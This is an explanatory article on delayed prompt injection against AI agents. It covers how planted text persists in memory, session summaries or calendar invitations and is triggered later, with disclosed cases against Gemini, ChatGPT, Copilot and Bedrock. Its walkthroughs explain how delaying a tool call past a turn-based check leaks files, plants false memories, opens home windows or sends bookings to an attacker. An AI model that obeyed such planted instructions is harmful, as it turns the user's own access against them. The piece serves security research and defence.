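# Instructions that wait for a future event in AI agent environments

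## How an instruction can be left for an AI agent to act on later

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, which are functions the surrounding software lets it use, such as a web search, a mailbox or a command line. The model writes a call, the software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. Some of this text contains instructions, and an instruction can be meant for later, such as when the user answers, a date arrives or a file changes. If an outsider planted such an instruction, it is a delayed instruction, and the event that makes the agent act on it is the trigger. Months can pass between the instruction and the trigger, and by then the agent may be working on a job unrelated to the page or email the text came from.

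A model's context is all the text in front of it when it chooses a step, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. Using a model does not change its weights, so anything an agent is to use later must be stored outside the model and brought back into the context. This stored information is the agent's persistent state. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study three forms of it in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*. Session history is the record of earlier exchanges, which the software leaves in the context. Memory is a store of notes that the agent writes in one session and reads in later ones. A skill is a reusable written procedure that the agent loads when a task seems to call for it. Ordinary files also carry information forward when an agent reopens them.

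### Why a model cannot be sure whose words it is reading

Someone other than the user can place instructions in content an AI agent reads, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, if a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs and a candidate hides a line in a CV asking for approval, the model may approve the candidate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models lack the separation between commands and data that most software can enforce. A database that uses parameterised queries will never run text a customer typed into a form as a command. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one stretch of text as an instruction and another as material to work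 on.

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) compares language models, which take in everything on one channel, to the old telephone network. That network carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a whistle into the receiver could control the switch until a new standard in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel.

Developers label each stretch of text in that channel as coming from the system, the user, the assistant itself or a tool, and they train models to use what a tool returns without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far these labels determine what happens inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical passages wrapped in different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied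 the classifiers to text whose label and style disagreed, the results followed the style. Text that sounded like a user was classified as user text even when it was labelled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Training may add to the problem. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models trust tool output because it is usually right in their training examples; a search result or a program's output is often more accurate than the user. If so, this would help explain why a model that has learned to ignore stray commands can still accept a false fact.

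A model can resist commands and still let a third party's text change its task, as happened in a small experiment reported in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. The file's text layer also held a sixth question, invisible on the page, and several hidden notes addressed to AI systems. Neither assistant visibly complied with the notes. Both solved the sixth question, and Codex did so in the same answer sheet where it said it was treating embedded notes as content and not as instructions. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

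Models are getting better at resisting prompt injection. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to that date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed into the chat and 3.77% of those hidden in content the agent processes. The two tests differ, so these rates are not closely comparable. An agent may read hundreds of outside documents a week, so an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed even if only a few per cent of hostile documents work. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher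 Warns* (2026). David C doubts that anyone will ever fix it completely, so the post recommends limiting what an agent can do after it has read a stranger's text.

### Conditional instructions are ordinary

An agent can't simply refuse every instruction of the form "when this happens, do that", because people use agents for such tasks. They ask an agent to file an invoice when it arrives, tell them if a fare drops, or run the tests after every change to the code. Developers write conditional instructions too. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that system prompts commonly contain a standing rule to save whatever seems relevant or important, which is an instruction to act later on text that nobody has seen yet.

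Whether a sentence is safe depends on who wrote it and whether that person had the authority to direct the agent, much more than on its form. A model has no reliable way of knowing either of these things. Delay makes this worse, because stored text tends to lose even the source label it arrived with.

### Planting, persistence, triggering

Li and colleagues formally describe the pattern, which they call a Sleeper Attack. They divide it into two stages, planting and trigger. The persistence mentioned in their title links the two, and is easiest to follow as a separate stage.

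Their unit is the interaction: everything an agent does in response to one user query. Number the interactions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The history of an interaction, h(t), has three parts: the user's query, the persistent state s(t) as it stood at that point, and the sequence of actions the agent took, each with the observation that came back. When the interaction ends, the system updates its state:

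s(t+1) = f(s(t), h(t))

Here f is the system's rule for what to keep. The information the agent carries into the next request, s(t+1), depends on what it carried into this one and on everything that happened in between, including any text a tool returned. If an outsider wrote some of that text, f can copy it or a summary of it into s(t+1).

The definition also uses an indicator, U, which equals 1 if the attacker reaches the goal during an interaction and 0 if not. In an ordinary prompt injection, the agent reads the text and misbehaves while still working on the same request, so U(h(t)) = 1. In a Sleeper Attack, U(h(t)) = 0 when the text is planted, and U(h(t+k)) = 1 k requests later. Because k counts requests rather than days, k = 1 could mean a delay of ten seconds or half a year.

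A test that stops at the end of interaction t will record a pass, and a monitor that checks only external input during interaction t+k will miss the attack because the hostile text is already in the agent's own state. Li and colleagues found that several models that mostly resisted immediate attacks were much weaker against delayed ones.

To work later, a planted instruction has to be saved in the agent's memory, remain there and be retrieved. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which agents come to write long-term memory. An agent may follow an explicit request to remember something, apply a standing rule about saving relevant material, summarise a long history when the context fills up or the session closes, or turn a finished task into a skill. In the last three cases the model selects what to keep, and an outsider can try to influence that selection without asking the agent to remember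 anything. Dash and colleagues write that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. A sentence from a stranger's web page can therefore return as one of the agent's own notes.

Any of these steps can fail. The agent may not save the text, may save a harmless paraphrase of it, or may never look it up.

### What sets the action off

The quickest trigger is the user's next reply. An attacker can count on getting one, often within a minute, and can roughly predict what it will be. A later request on a related subject takes longer and is less certain, because the agent must also retrieve the right note. All the triggers in Li and colleagues' experiments are later user requests. Dash and colleagues likewise tested whether a stored entry took effect by asking the agent a related question in a new session.

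An instruction can also wait for a date, but a date alone cannot start the agent, because a model does not run between calls. Either other software has to start the agent on schedule, or the agent has to check the date while doing something else. The formal description above assumes that a user types a query, so it fits a scheduled run only if the saved task is treated as the query. A changed file can act as a trigger when the agent rereads it, and the change may come from the attacker, a colleague or the agent itself. A response from a tool or an API (the interface through which one program queries another) can also be a trigger. Whoever runs the service decides what it returns and when, so an attacker who runs it does not have to wait for the user to say anything in particular.

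The trigger, the event that leads the agent to act on an instruction, is easily confused with the carrier, which brings the text into the agent's context. Suppose a calendar entry for 14 March has an instruction in its description. The agent reads it on 2 March, when the user asks what the month looks like, and acts on it when the user next replies. The calendar entry is the carrier and the reply is the trigger, so nothing happens on 14 March. Conversely, an instruction that arrives by email may apply from a certain date. The difference matters for defence because a filter on calendar text targets the carrier, while a confirmation step before a risky action works after the trigger, wherever the text came from.

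### Delayed instructions and planted facts

A planted fact is false information in persistent state, such as a wrong account number or supplier address, that misdirects a later, legitimate request. If the user asks for a payment, for example, the agent makes it, but the money goes to the wrong place. The planted text contains no instruction and no stated trigger, and any request that relies on the false detail can set off the attack. Checking whether the user asked for the action does not help, because the user did. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate strategy and conclude that a check has to cover the details of an action as well as the action itself. They also distinguish a variant of the delayed instruction in which the agent first asks the user for missing information and then uses it for the attacker's purpose.

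Dash and colleagues sort the ways text gets into memory into six classes. They tested each class on one or both of the agent systems OpenClaw and HERMES, and counted how often the planted content entered the memory store.

| Class | How the outsider's text gets saved | Saved, OpenClaw | Saved, HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Command Insertion | It asks the agent outright to remember something | 18.3% | 42.7% |
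| Conditional Command Insertion | It asks for the save only once the user gives a common affirmative reply | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Salience-driven Compaction Poisoning | It repeats a claim until the agent's summary includes it | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| Policy Conformant Fact Injection | It states a false fact that looks worth keeping | 8.3% | 64.5% |
| False Precedent Insertion | It imitates the record of a past task that went well | 31.7% | 73.3% |
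| Skill-Procedure Insertion | It adds a step to a task that the agent then turns into a skill | not applicable | 58.3% |

In the conditional class, the user's reply triggers only the write to memory. The later harm needs a second trigger, usually a related request in another session. On OpenClaw, conditional instructions got content into memory almost four times as often as plain commands did. This may be because the save looks more legitimate when it follows something the user said, though the experiment does not establish that.

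Saved entries also don't always affect later sessions. Of the conditional-class entries saved to memory, 13.8% influenced the follow-up session on OpenClaw, compared with 92.8% on HERMES. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from how the systems handle memory. HERMES loads its stored notes into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw looks them up only when the model calls a search tool. How other models would behave in either system is unknown.

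### A harmless case from start to finish

Suppose a gardener uses an agent that has web search, a memory, and a standing rule to save useful notes. The memory, s(1), holds two notes: her garden faces south, and she avoids pesticides.

On Monday, in interaction 1, she asks for a comparison of tomato varieties. One of the pages the agent opens includes a line from the page's owner asking AI assistants to put a drawing of a sunflower at the bottom of any planting calendar they make in future. The agent produces a sound comparison with no sunflower, so U(h(1)) = 0. It also records in a third note that planting calendars should end with a sunflower. This is the planting stage, and s(2) now contains the note.

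Over the next two weeks she asks the agent to draft a message to a neighbour (interaction 2) and to convert a recipe to metric (interaction 3). Neither task involves calendars, so the note stays where it is.

In interaction 4, she asks for a spring planting calendar, and this request is the trigger. The agent looks up its notes on her garden and finds three short ones in the same format, two that came from her and one that came from a stranger. It produces the calendar with a sunflower at the bottom. Here, U(h(4)) = 1 and k = 3. The carrier was a web page that the agent has not opened for two weeks, and the log of interaction 4 contains only her request, the agent's notes and the finished calendar. To find out where the sunflower came from, she would have to check the log of interaction 1, if the software kept it.

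If the page had instead given the wrong date for the last frost in her town, and the agent had saved it, the calendar would have looked exactly like the one she asked for, but its date for planting the tomatoes outside would have been three weeks too early.

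## Gemini: an action held back until the user's next reply

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed twice on Google's assistant Gemini that delaying an action until the user's next reply can get past a safeguard. In this technique, which he calls delayed tool invocation, an outsider writes text telling the assistant to use a tool only after the user sends another message, when a check on that tool may no longer apply. He demonstrated it first with a tool that reads a user's files and then with one that writes to the assistant's memory.

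### The Workspace extension

In November 2023, Rehberger tested which tools an outsider's text could trigger in Gemini, which Google then called Bard. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, a 2024 post on his blog, describes the tests. Hostile content, in an image for example, could make the assistant call the extensions (Google's word for these tools) for flights, hotels and YouTube. It did not call the Workspace extension, which can open the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google had restricted that extension on purpose. If outside material entered the conversation during a turn (one user message and everything the assistant does in response), the assistant would not use the Workspace extension in that turn.

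The restriction addresses what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority gets a program with that authority to act for them. Gemini works with the user's permissions even when it follows instructions in a stranger's email, so it can read files in the user's Google Drive that the stranger can't. Without the restriction, such an email could have made Gemini fetch a private document as soon as the user asked for a summary of the email.

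Rehberger's test email contained an instruction to use the Workspace extension once the user made another request. Gemini retrieved the email but did not use the extension. When the user then asked for something else, which met the condition, Gemini searched the user's Drive for a document about cats and printed its contents in the chat.

This changed nothing in the account, and the document appeared only on the user's own screen. Google had already blocked one way to leak data, in which an assistant displays an image from an attacker's server and puts private text in the image's address. Rehberger therefore considered the impact limited at the time, but warned that it would be high if someone found another way to leak data or if Google added an extension that could write as well as read. Google told him it was tracking the issue.

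### Why the second turn passed the check

In Li and colleagues' notation, this is a Sleeper Attack with k = 1, the shortest delay their definition allows. Rehberger inferred that the restriction depended on what had arrived during the current turn. The model's context, however, also held everything from the previous turn.

| | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | To see an email | Help with something else |
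| Outside text arrives during this turn | Yes | No |
| Outside text is in the context | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini can use the Workspace extension | No | Yes |

The user's message also makes the second turn look legitimate, because the tool call follows a request the user has just typed. A permission check that considers only this turn can easily treat the call as something the user wanted, even though the instruction to open the document came from whoever wrote the email. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists bypassing this kind of control as a reason for an attacker to wait.

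Google could have kept the restriction in place as long as outside text remained in the context. That would be safer but annoying, because one summarised email would keep the assistant from accessing the user's documents for the rest of the conversation. Rehberger later recommended a milder rule, that the assistant should ask before any sensitive action once untrusted material is in the conversation. This only helps if the question makes clear which action the user is approving.

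### A false memory

Google later gave Gemini a tool that could write to a long-term memory, at first only for Gemini Advanced subscribers. In autumn 2024, Rehberger subscribed for a month to test whether a document could alter that memory. He published the result in February 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. Gemini generally avoided using sensitive tools, apparently including the memory tool, while processing untrusted content.

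In the demonstration, a user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained a hidden instruction, then asked for a summary. The instruction told Gemini to change its memory once the user gave a short, ordinary answer in the same conversation, whether agreeing or declining. After the reply, Gemini saved a nickname, an age of 102, a fondness for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was, to confirm that it would use what it had stored.

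The user's reply triggers only the write to memory, as in Dash and colleagues' conditional class. Gemini then holds a planted fact, which can mislead it in any later conversation where that fact is relevant.

Gemini showed a clear indicator when it used the memory tool, with a link to the page where users could see what it had saved. But it did not require the user's permission before saving, so a user who missed the indicator would keep the false entries. Rehberger recommended that Google require explicit confirmation before Gemini saves anything.

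### Low likelihood, low impact?

Rehberger reported the memory problem to Google in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the underlying technique. According to Embrace The Red, Google assessed the memory problem as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it. Rehberger does not give Google's reasons.

A low likelihood is easy to defend, because the user has to give Gemini a hostile document, continue the same conversation and overlook the notice, and only paying subscribers had the feature. Rehberger agrees that the attack partly depends on tricking the user, but he thinks getting someone to continue a conversation is "probably not that difficult". He is surely right, since people normally reply in a chat. It is much harder to say how often people upload hostile documents, and his post doesn't estimate this or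 give a success rate. The post therefore shows that the attack could work, but not how reliably.

The two sides may be measuring impact differently. Rehberger accepts that such attacks may be infrequent but argues that they can still significantly affect one person, because false memories can influence later answers and decisions. A vendor rating the risk across all its users could agree and still rate the total risk as low.

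The low impact rating looks reasonable for the demonstration, which left a joke about someone's age that the user can delete, but too low for the technique. A stranger had used a document to write to a store that Gemini draws on in later conversations, and the harm would depend on what the stranger chose to write and which tools Gemini had by then. Other researchers soon used the same delay, with text planted in calendar invitations, to have Gemini operate devices in a home.

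### What Google has fixed

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Google later blocked the technique. In the company's earlier calendar research, delayed instructions had worked on Gemini's other tools but had always failed to save anything to long-term memory or schedule a recurring action. SafeBreach's researcher suspected a stricter check on these features. If so, Google may have tightened the memory tool after Rehberger's report, though nobody has confirmed this. Google then introduced a broader defence, and when SafeBreach tried the known technique again, Gemini refused every time.

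The researcher then found a way around the new defence that made it possible to write to memory again, and reported it on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had stopped the reported attacks by improving its content classifier, a model that screens incoming material for hostile instructions. Rehberger had promised to update his own post if he heard of a fix, but has not done so. The public evidence that Google has dealt with delayed actions therefore comes mainly from SafeBreach.

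Google also uses defences that depend less on recognising hostile text, which a classifier may miss when the wording is new. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a system that can ask the user to confirm risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also describes policies on tool chaining, which govern how one tool call may lead to another. Google can change these policies by editing a configuration, without first retraining a model. Gavish, who works on Google's security team for generative AI, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and left, and reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no rates.

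Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says users can now view, edit and delete what Gemini has saved under a setting called Personal context. Google also tells administrators that Gemini notifies users when it blocks a suspicious email or document. These warnings appear only when Gemini detects the threat, so if it misses one, the user has to notice the change to the memory.

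### The same pattern in ChatGPT

Rehberger tried to plant memories in OpenAI's ChatGPT several months before he tried it on Gemini. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes the three sources of outside text he tested in May 2024. A document from a connected Google Drive or an uploaded image could make ChatGPT write to memory immediately, but a web page could not, because ChatGPT refused to use the memory tool after reading it.

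Rehberger first suspected a firm rule against using tools after browsing, but further tests convinced him that the only obstacle was the model's own resistance. A delayed instruction got past it a few times, though he called the method "flaky". A delay is useful to an attacker mainly for getting around an obstacle. Attacks on ChatGPT needed no delay where nothing blocked them, so a product can be vulnerable to planted memories without being especially vulnerable to delayed instructions.

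OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. ChatGPT did notify users when it updated its memory, and they could click the notice to see the change. Rehberger objected that a stranger who can add or erase someone's memories has broken the integrity of that person's data, which is a security issue by any ordinary definition. In one attempt, he had created dozens of false memories.

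In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published in September 2024, he then showed that a web page could plant an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's macOS app. Afterward, the app sends the attacker everything the user types and everything ChatGPT answers, including in new conversations. The stored memory is the delayed instruction, and every later message triggers it.

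OpenAI fixed this that month by closing the route through which the text left the app, which stopped the worst consequence Rehberger had shown. Websites and documents could still write to memory, so users' safety depended on there being no other way out. In 2025 he described another in Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. It let hostile content send out a user's recent chat history, and potentially their stored memories, and it needed no delay. He had reported the weakness behind it in October 2024, and in the month before he published, he asked OpenAI for an update several times without getting one.

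### Microsoft's Copilots

Rehberger's 2026 talk at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore extended the pattern to a third company, Microsoft. In the written version, Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he reports planting memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, and in the separate consumer Copilot. One false memory made the office assistant answer English questions in Mandarin. A more serious attack used the same delay as the Gemini attack. The user asked for a summary of a document and then gave a short reply, either positive or negative. Copilot then saved an instruction that made it send out passwords and codes the user shared in later conversations. The only sign of the change was a line in small type under the user's message saying that Copilot had updated its memory.

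In Gemini, the delay bypassed a restriction on when the assistant could use certain tools. Rehberger says that in Copilot it mostly bypassed guardrails, the softer measures that make a model less likely to follow hostile text, and so made the attack more reliable. A product with no turn-based check can therefore still be vulnerable to delayed attacks.

Microsoft reported fixing the memory attacks in December 2025 and the leak from the office assistant on 5 March 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix is probably more training and filtering, which, like Google's classifier, would make attacks less likely to succeed but not rule them out. He also argues that an assistant should save a memory by itself only when the user's original message clearly asked it to, and should otherwise suggest the memory and wait.

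Rehberger found the pattern in four products from three companies, not just in Gemini, although he was looking for it and doesn't say how many other assistants he tested without finding it. Others have found related problems. In an undated case study of delayed tool invocation, Microsoft names him as the first finder and credits two more researchers, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. Microsoft concludes that defences limited to a single turn are insufficient for systems with memory.

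Microsoft now says that its office assistant is designed to check every explicit memory write against what the user intended, and that it records memory updates in an organisation's audit logs. Checking intent is closer to the right test than checking whether the user has just spoken. The logging is probably new, because according to Embrace The Red, Microsoft's documentation still said in April 2026 that memory actions left no entries in those logs. Before that change, a company that found a strange memory in an employee's assistant could not have used the logs to find out when it appeared.

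## Gemini: instructions hidden in calendar invitations

A stranger can often put text in someone's calendar by sending an invitation. Gemini reads the calendar to answer questions about it, and two groups of researchers used invitations to make it act against its user. In both cases the hostile text had no effect until the user asked Gemini about the calendar. The event's date did not trigger the text, so the harm could come days before the meeting.

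### Fourteen scenarios

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Gemini on the web, Gemini on a phone, and the version of Google Assistant that runs on Gemini, using only their own accounts. The attacker needs a laptop and the victim's email address, but no expertise in machine learning. The attacker sends a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title, or an email with one in its subject line, then waits for the victim to ask Gemini about upcoming events or recent mail.

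The invitation first has to reach the calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers assume that most people keep the default setting, but give no figures. Accepting only known senders would not help against a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whom the researchers consider possible attackers.

The paper describes new demonstrations of 11 of its 14 scenarios. The researchers infer the phishing scenario from a test in which Gemini recommended a link the attacker chose, and they base the disinformation scenario on Rehberger's false-memory attack. They describe a worm that would email itself to the user's contacts, but they did not build it. The table gives their ratings before and after a set of defences they propose.

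| What Gemini did | What the user did first | Risk | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read out abusive text | Asked about the calendar | High | Low |
| Promoted a crowdfunding project | Asked about the calendar, then sent almost any message | Medium | Very low |
| Deleted or added an event | Asked about the calendar, then sent almost any message | Medium | Very low |
| Opened the windows at home | Asked about the calendar, then gave a common reply | Critical | Medium |
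| Turned on the boiler | The same | High | Low |
| Turned on the lights | The same | High | Low |
| Downloaded a file to the phone | The same | Medium | Very low |
| Revealed the user's rough location | The same | High | Low |
| Streamed video of the user over Zoom | The same | Critical | Medium |
| Sent out the titles of meetings | The same | Very high | Medium |
| Sent out the subject of an email | Asked about email, then gave a common reply | Critical | Medium |

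Eight of the scenarios therefore needed a second condition, a polite reply of the kind people give without thinking. They needed it because Google built the assistant around a central model, which plans the work and hands parts of it to specialised components for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the central model can start a component, and each component returns just its output. The calendar component can't open a window, but its output includes the titles of the user's events, so the instruction reached the central model. The attack then used delayed tool invocation, as Rehberger's attacks had. In Li and colleagues' terms, the calendar question was the planting stage, the reply was the trigger, and k = 1.

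### What the risk ratings measure

Nassi and colleagues adapted their rating method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. An attack's impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Opening the windows rates as critical because someone could photograph the user at home, and a burglar could also climb in. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for equipment, expertise, timing, prior knowledge, preparation and what the user has to do. By the paper's definitions, nearly every attack scores

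(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". This tells us how easy an attack is to mount, which is different from how often it works or how often anyone tries it. The researchers report no success rates.

The researchers rated ten of the 14 scenarios as high risk or worse, which is 71%, although the abstract gives 73%. They rated only disinformation through a false memory as low risk, so they and Google roughly agreed about the overall risk of Rehberger's demonstration, though not about its likelihood.

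The ratings in the last column depend on the researchers' guess that, with all the proposed defences in place, future attackers would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. This lowers the average of the six scores to 7/6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one of the scores had been a point higher, every attack would have been rated "moderately likely".

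Google deployed its own defences, which only partly match those in the paper. Yair, a SafeBreach researcher, later bypassed Google's. The Hacker News (2026) reports that there is no evidence of that method being used in a real attack.

### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to work on them. Google says in a statement in the paper that it now requires user approval for risky operations that involve Workspace data, control devices or cross from one application to another. It also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a content classifier. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and reports that its defences were robust, but gives no rates.

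The approval step probably matters most for the home devices, because it comes just before the window opens and does not depend on the classifier.

Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on the live product. In the same statement, Google credited the researchers with helping to "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

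### Miggo's leak of private meetings

*Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (SiliconANGLE, 19 January 2026) describes another calendar attack, which the security company Miggo disclosed the same day. This time the instruction was in the invitation's description. When the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on Saturday, Gemini loaded the relevant events to answer it.

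Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for one day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description. It told the user only that the time was free. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the summary in the new event.

The user's question triggered the planted instructions, without a second message. The planted text named a date, Saturday 19 July, but only to specify which day's meetings to summarise. Miggo describes the leak as happening without direct user interaction, which overstates it, because somebody had to ask Gemini about the calendar.

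The instruction was worded to apply when the user asked about an event. Gemini read it only because the user had asked, so the condition was met as soon as the text entered the context. By Li and colleagues' definition, this is an ordinary prompt injection, with U(h(t)) = 1 in the interaction where the agent first reads the text. The long wait came before that, while the invitation sat unread in the calendar. A tester could catch this attack by planting such an invitation and asking one question about the calendar. To catch the attack on the windows, the tester would also have to reply to Gemini's answer.

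Google confirmed the finding and mitigated it, but Miggo does not explain what changed. The test probably dates from around the middle of 2025, since 19 July fell on a Saturday that year. Google was still rolling out its new defences then, so it is hard to tell how many of them the attack got past.

### Why a filter can pass a harmful instruction

The attack worked even though, according to Miggo, Google already had a separate language model looking for malicious prompts. Nothing in the wording was obviously dangerous. A manager might well ask for a summary of a day's meetings in a calendar entry that colleagues can read. A stranger could put the same request, word for word, in an invitation, and the assistant would leak private information by carrying it out.

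A filter that checks only the wording must treat both requests the same way, so it either misses the attack or blocks the manager's legitimate request too. To tell them apart, the filter needs information about who wrote the text and, ideally, who will be able to read the result. It helps to identify text that came from an invitation, because the filter can then be stricter. But invitations contain many legitimate requests, such as to bring last month's figures or reply by Friday, and the filter would still have to distinguish requests meant for the assistant from those meant for the guests.

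The invitations in the earlier study were easier to spot because their titles looked nothing like the names of meetings. A classifier trained on those titles could catch similar ones and still miss Miggo's text.

Miggo recommends tracking where data came from while the assistant is running. Nassi and colleagues propose that the system process a request twice, with and without the outside material, and ask the user to confirm if the outcomes differ. This check doesn't depend on judging the material's wording. In Miggo's case, a question about Saturday would lead to a new calendar event only in the run that included the invitation. The check would require extra computation. It looks more practical for actions than for the content of replies, because outside material often changes an answer for good reasons.

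### Layered defences and their critics

Google does not expect any one layer to stop every attack. It wants to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Another layer, not discussed above, surrounds outside content with reminders for the model to stick to the user's task.

According to Gavish, Google staff keep these layers up to date by reproducing each newly discovered attack, generating variants of it with AI, retraining the classifiers on some of the variants and testing them on others. They also simulate attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with a given defence switched on and then off. These tests should show fairly well how a defence handles variants of a known attack, but they are much less informative about attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.

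In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, a comment on the invitation study, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) writes that there is no way to block such attacks as a class, and that solving the problem will take new fundamental science. Andy Wen, who manages security products for Google Workspace, said the problem would be around "for a while", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*.

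Google and its critics disagree more over what would count as good enough, as Google and Rehberger did over the false memory. Engadget describes real attacks of this kind as "exceedingly rare", but an attacker targeting one person needs only one wording that works. The public record supports Google on known attacks, because the company fixed each one after researchers reported it. The critics have the better case on unknown attacks, because researchers kept finding new routes and Google has published no rates that would show how many remain.

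### How many public attacks persist

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) include the invitation study, but not Miggo's finding, in a set of 36 incidents and studies dated from February 2023 to January 2026. They divide an attack into seven possible stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement (spreading to other applications or users) and the final action. Five of them occur in the invitation study.

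In their table, 17 of the 36 cases had a persistence stage: none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024, and 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. One passage in the paper gives six for 2024, which would make the total 18, but the table and another passage both support five. The authors chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the count does not show how common persistence is in real attacks. Nassi and Schneier are also among the authors, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the invitation study.

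Not all of the 17 are delayed instructions in Li and colleagues' sense, either. Brodt and colleagues count text as persistent if it stays in an outside store, such as a mailbox or a calendar, until the assistant retrieves it. Nine of the 17, including the invitation study, fit this description. An email that makes an assistant leak data the first time the assistant reads it would count as persistent, even though the assistant had stored nothing.

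Another six persist without depending on a relevant search, for example in an assistant's long-term memory. One of the remaining two persists in a code repository, and the other lasts only for the session. The authors write that memory guarantees reactivation, but at most it guarantees that the text returns to the context. In Dash and colleagues' tests, saved entries did not always affect later sessions. Memory does have one clear advantage for an attacker, because deleting a hostile invitation removes it from later calendar searches but does not remove a note that the assistant has already saved from it.

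## Assistants' long-term memory: a laboratory demonstration and a commercial practice

Gemini saved Rehberger's false memories by calling a memory tool. Google could restrict that tool, and the user saw a notice when it was used. With some other agents, the surrounding software writes a summary of each conversation to memory when it ends, without a tool call. In October 2025, security researchers showed that a web page could plant an instruction in such a summary. Four months later, Microsoft reported that dozens of companies were trying to plant recommendations for themselves in people's AI assistants.

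### An instruction planted in a session summary

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the October demonstration in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. Unit 42 researchers Royce Lu and Jay Chen built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents. The assistant could book, look up and cancel trips, and read websites. Lu and Chen turned on the service's optional memory, gave each user a separate store, and kept Amazon's default prompts.

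When a session closes or times out, Bedrock gives the conversation to a language model and asks it for a summary of the user's goals and the assistant's actions. Developers can set Bedrock to keep these summaries for up to 365 days. Bedrock adds them to the agent's system prompt at the start of every later session.

The conversation includes whatever the agent's tools returned, so the summarising model also reads any web page the agent opened. In the demonstration, the user gave the assistant a link to a page about national parks and their nearest airports. The attacker had made the page and hidden in it text aimed at the summarising step. The assistant answered the user's question normally. When the session ended, the summary recorded what the user and assistant had done but also included the attacker's instruction under an invented heading.

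Several days later, the user came back to book a flight. The agent booked it correctly but also used its web-reading tool to send the booking details to the attacker's server, and nothing in the chat showed this. Bedrock loads the summary into every session, as HERMES does with its notes, so the attack did not depend on the agent looking up the right note.

The planted text also gained authority by passing through memory. It arrived as tool output, which developers train models not to obey, and came back in the system prompt, which models often prioritize over the user's own words. A rule like Google's, which keeps an assistant from using sensitive tools while it handles outside text, would not have stopped the save, because the agent never called a memory tool.

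Unit 42 discussed the research with Amazon before publishing it. Amazon welcomed the work but considered the problem easy to mitigate with existing Bedrock features, particularly Guardrails, a filter that can screen for prompt attacks. Lu and Chen had left Guardrails off to represent a minimally protected system. They agree that it can mitigate this attack, and they say the weakness lies in language models generally, not in Bedrock. They do not report testing the attack with Guardrails on, or how often it worked with Guardrails off.

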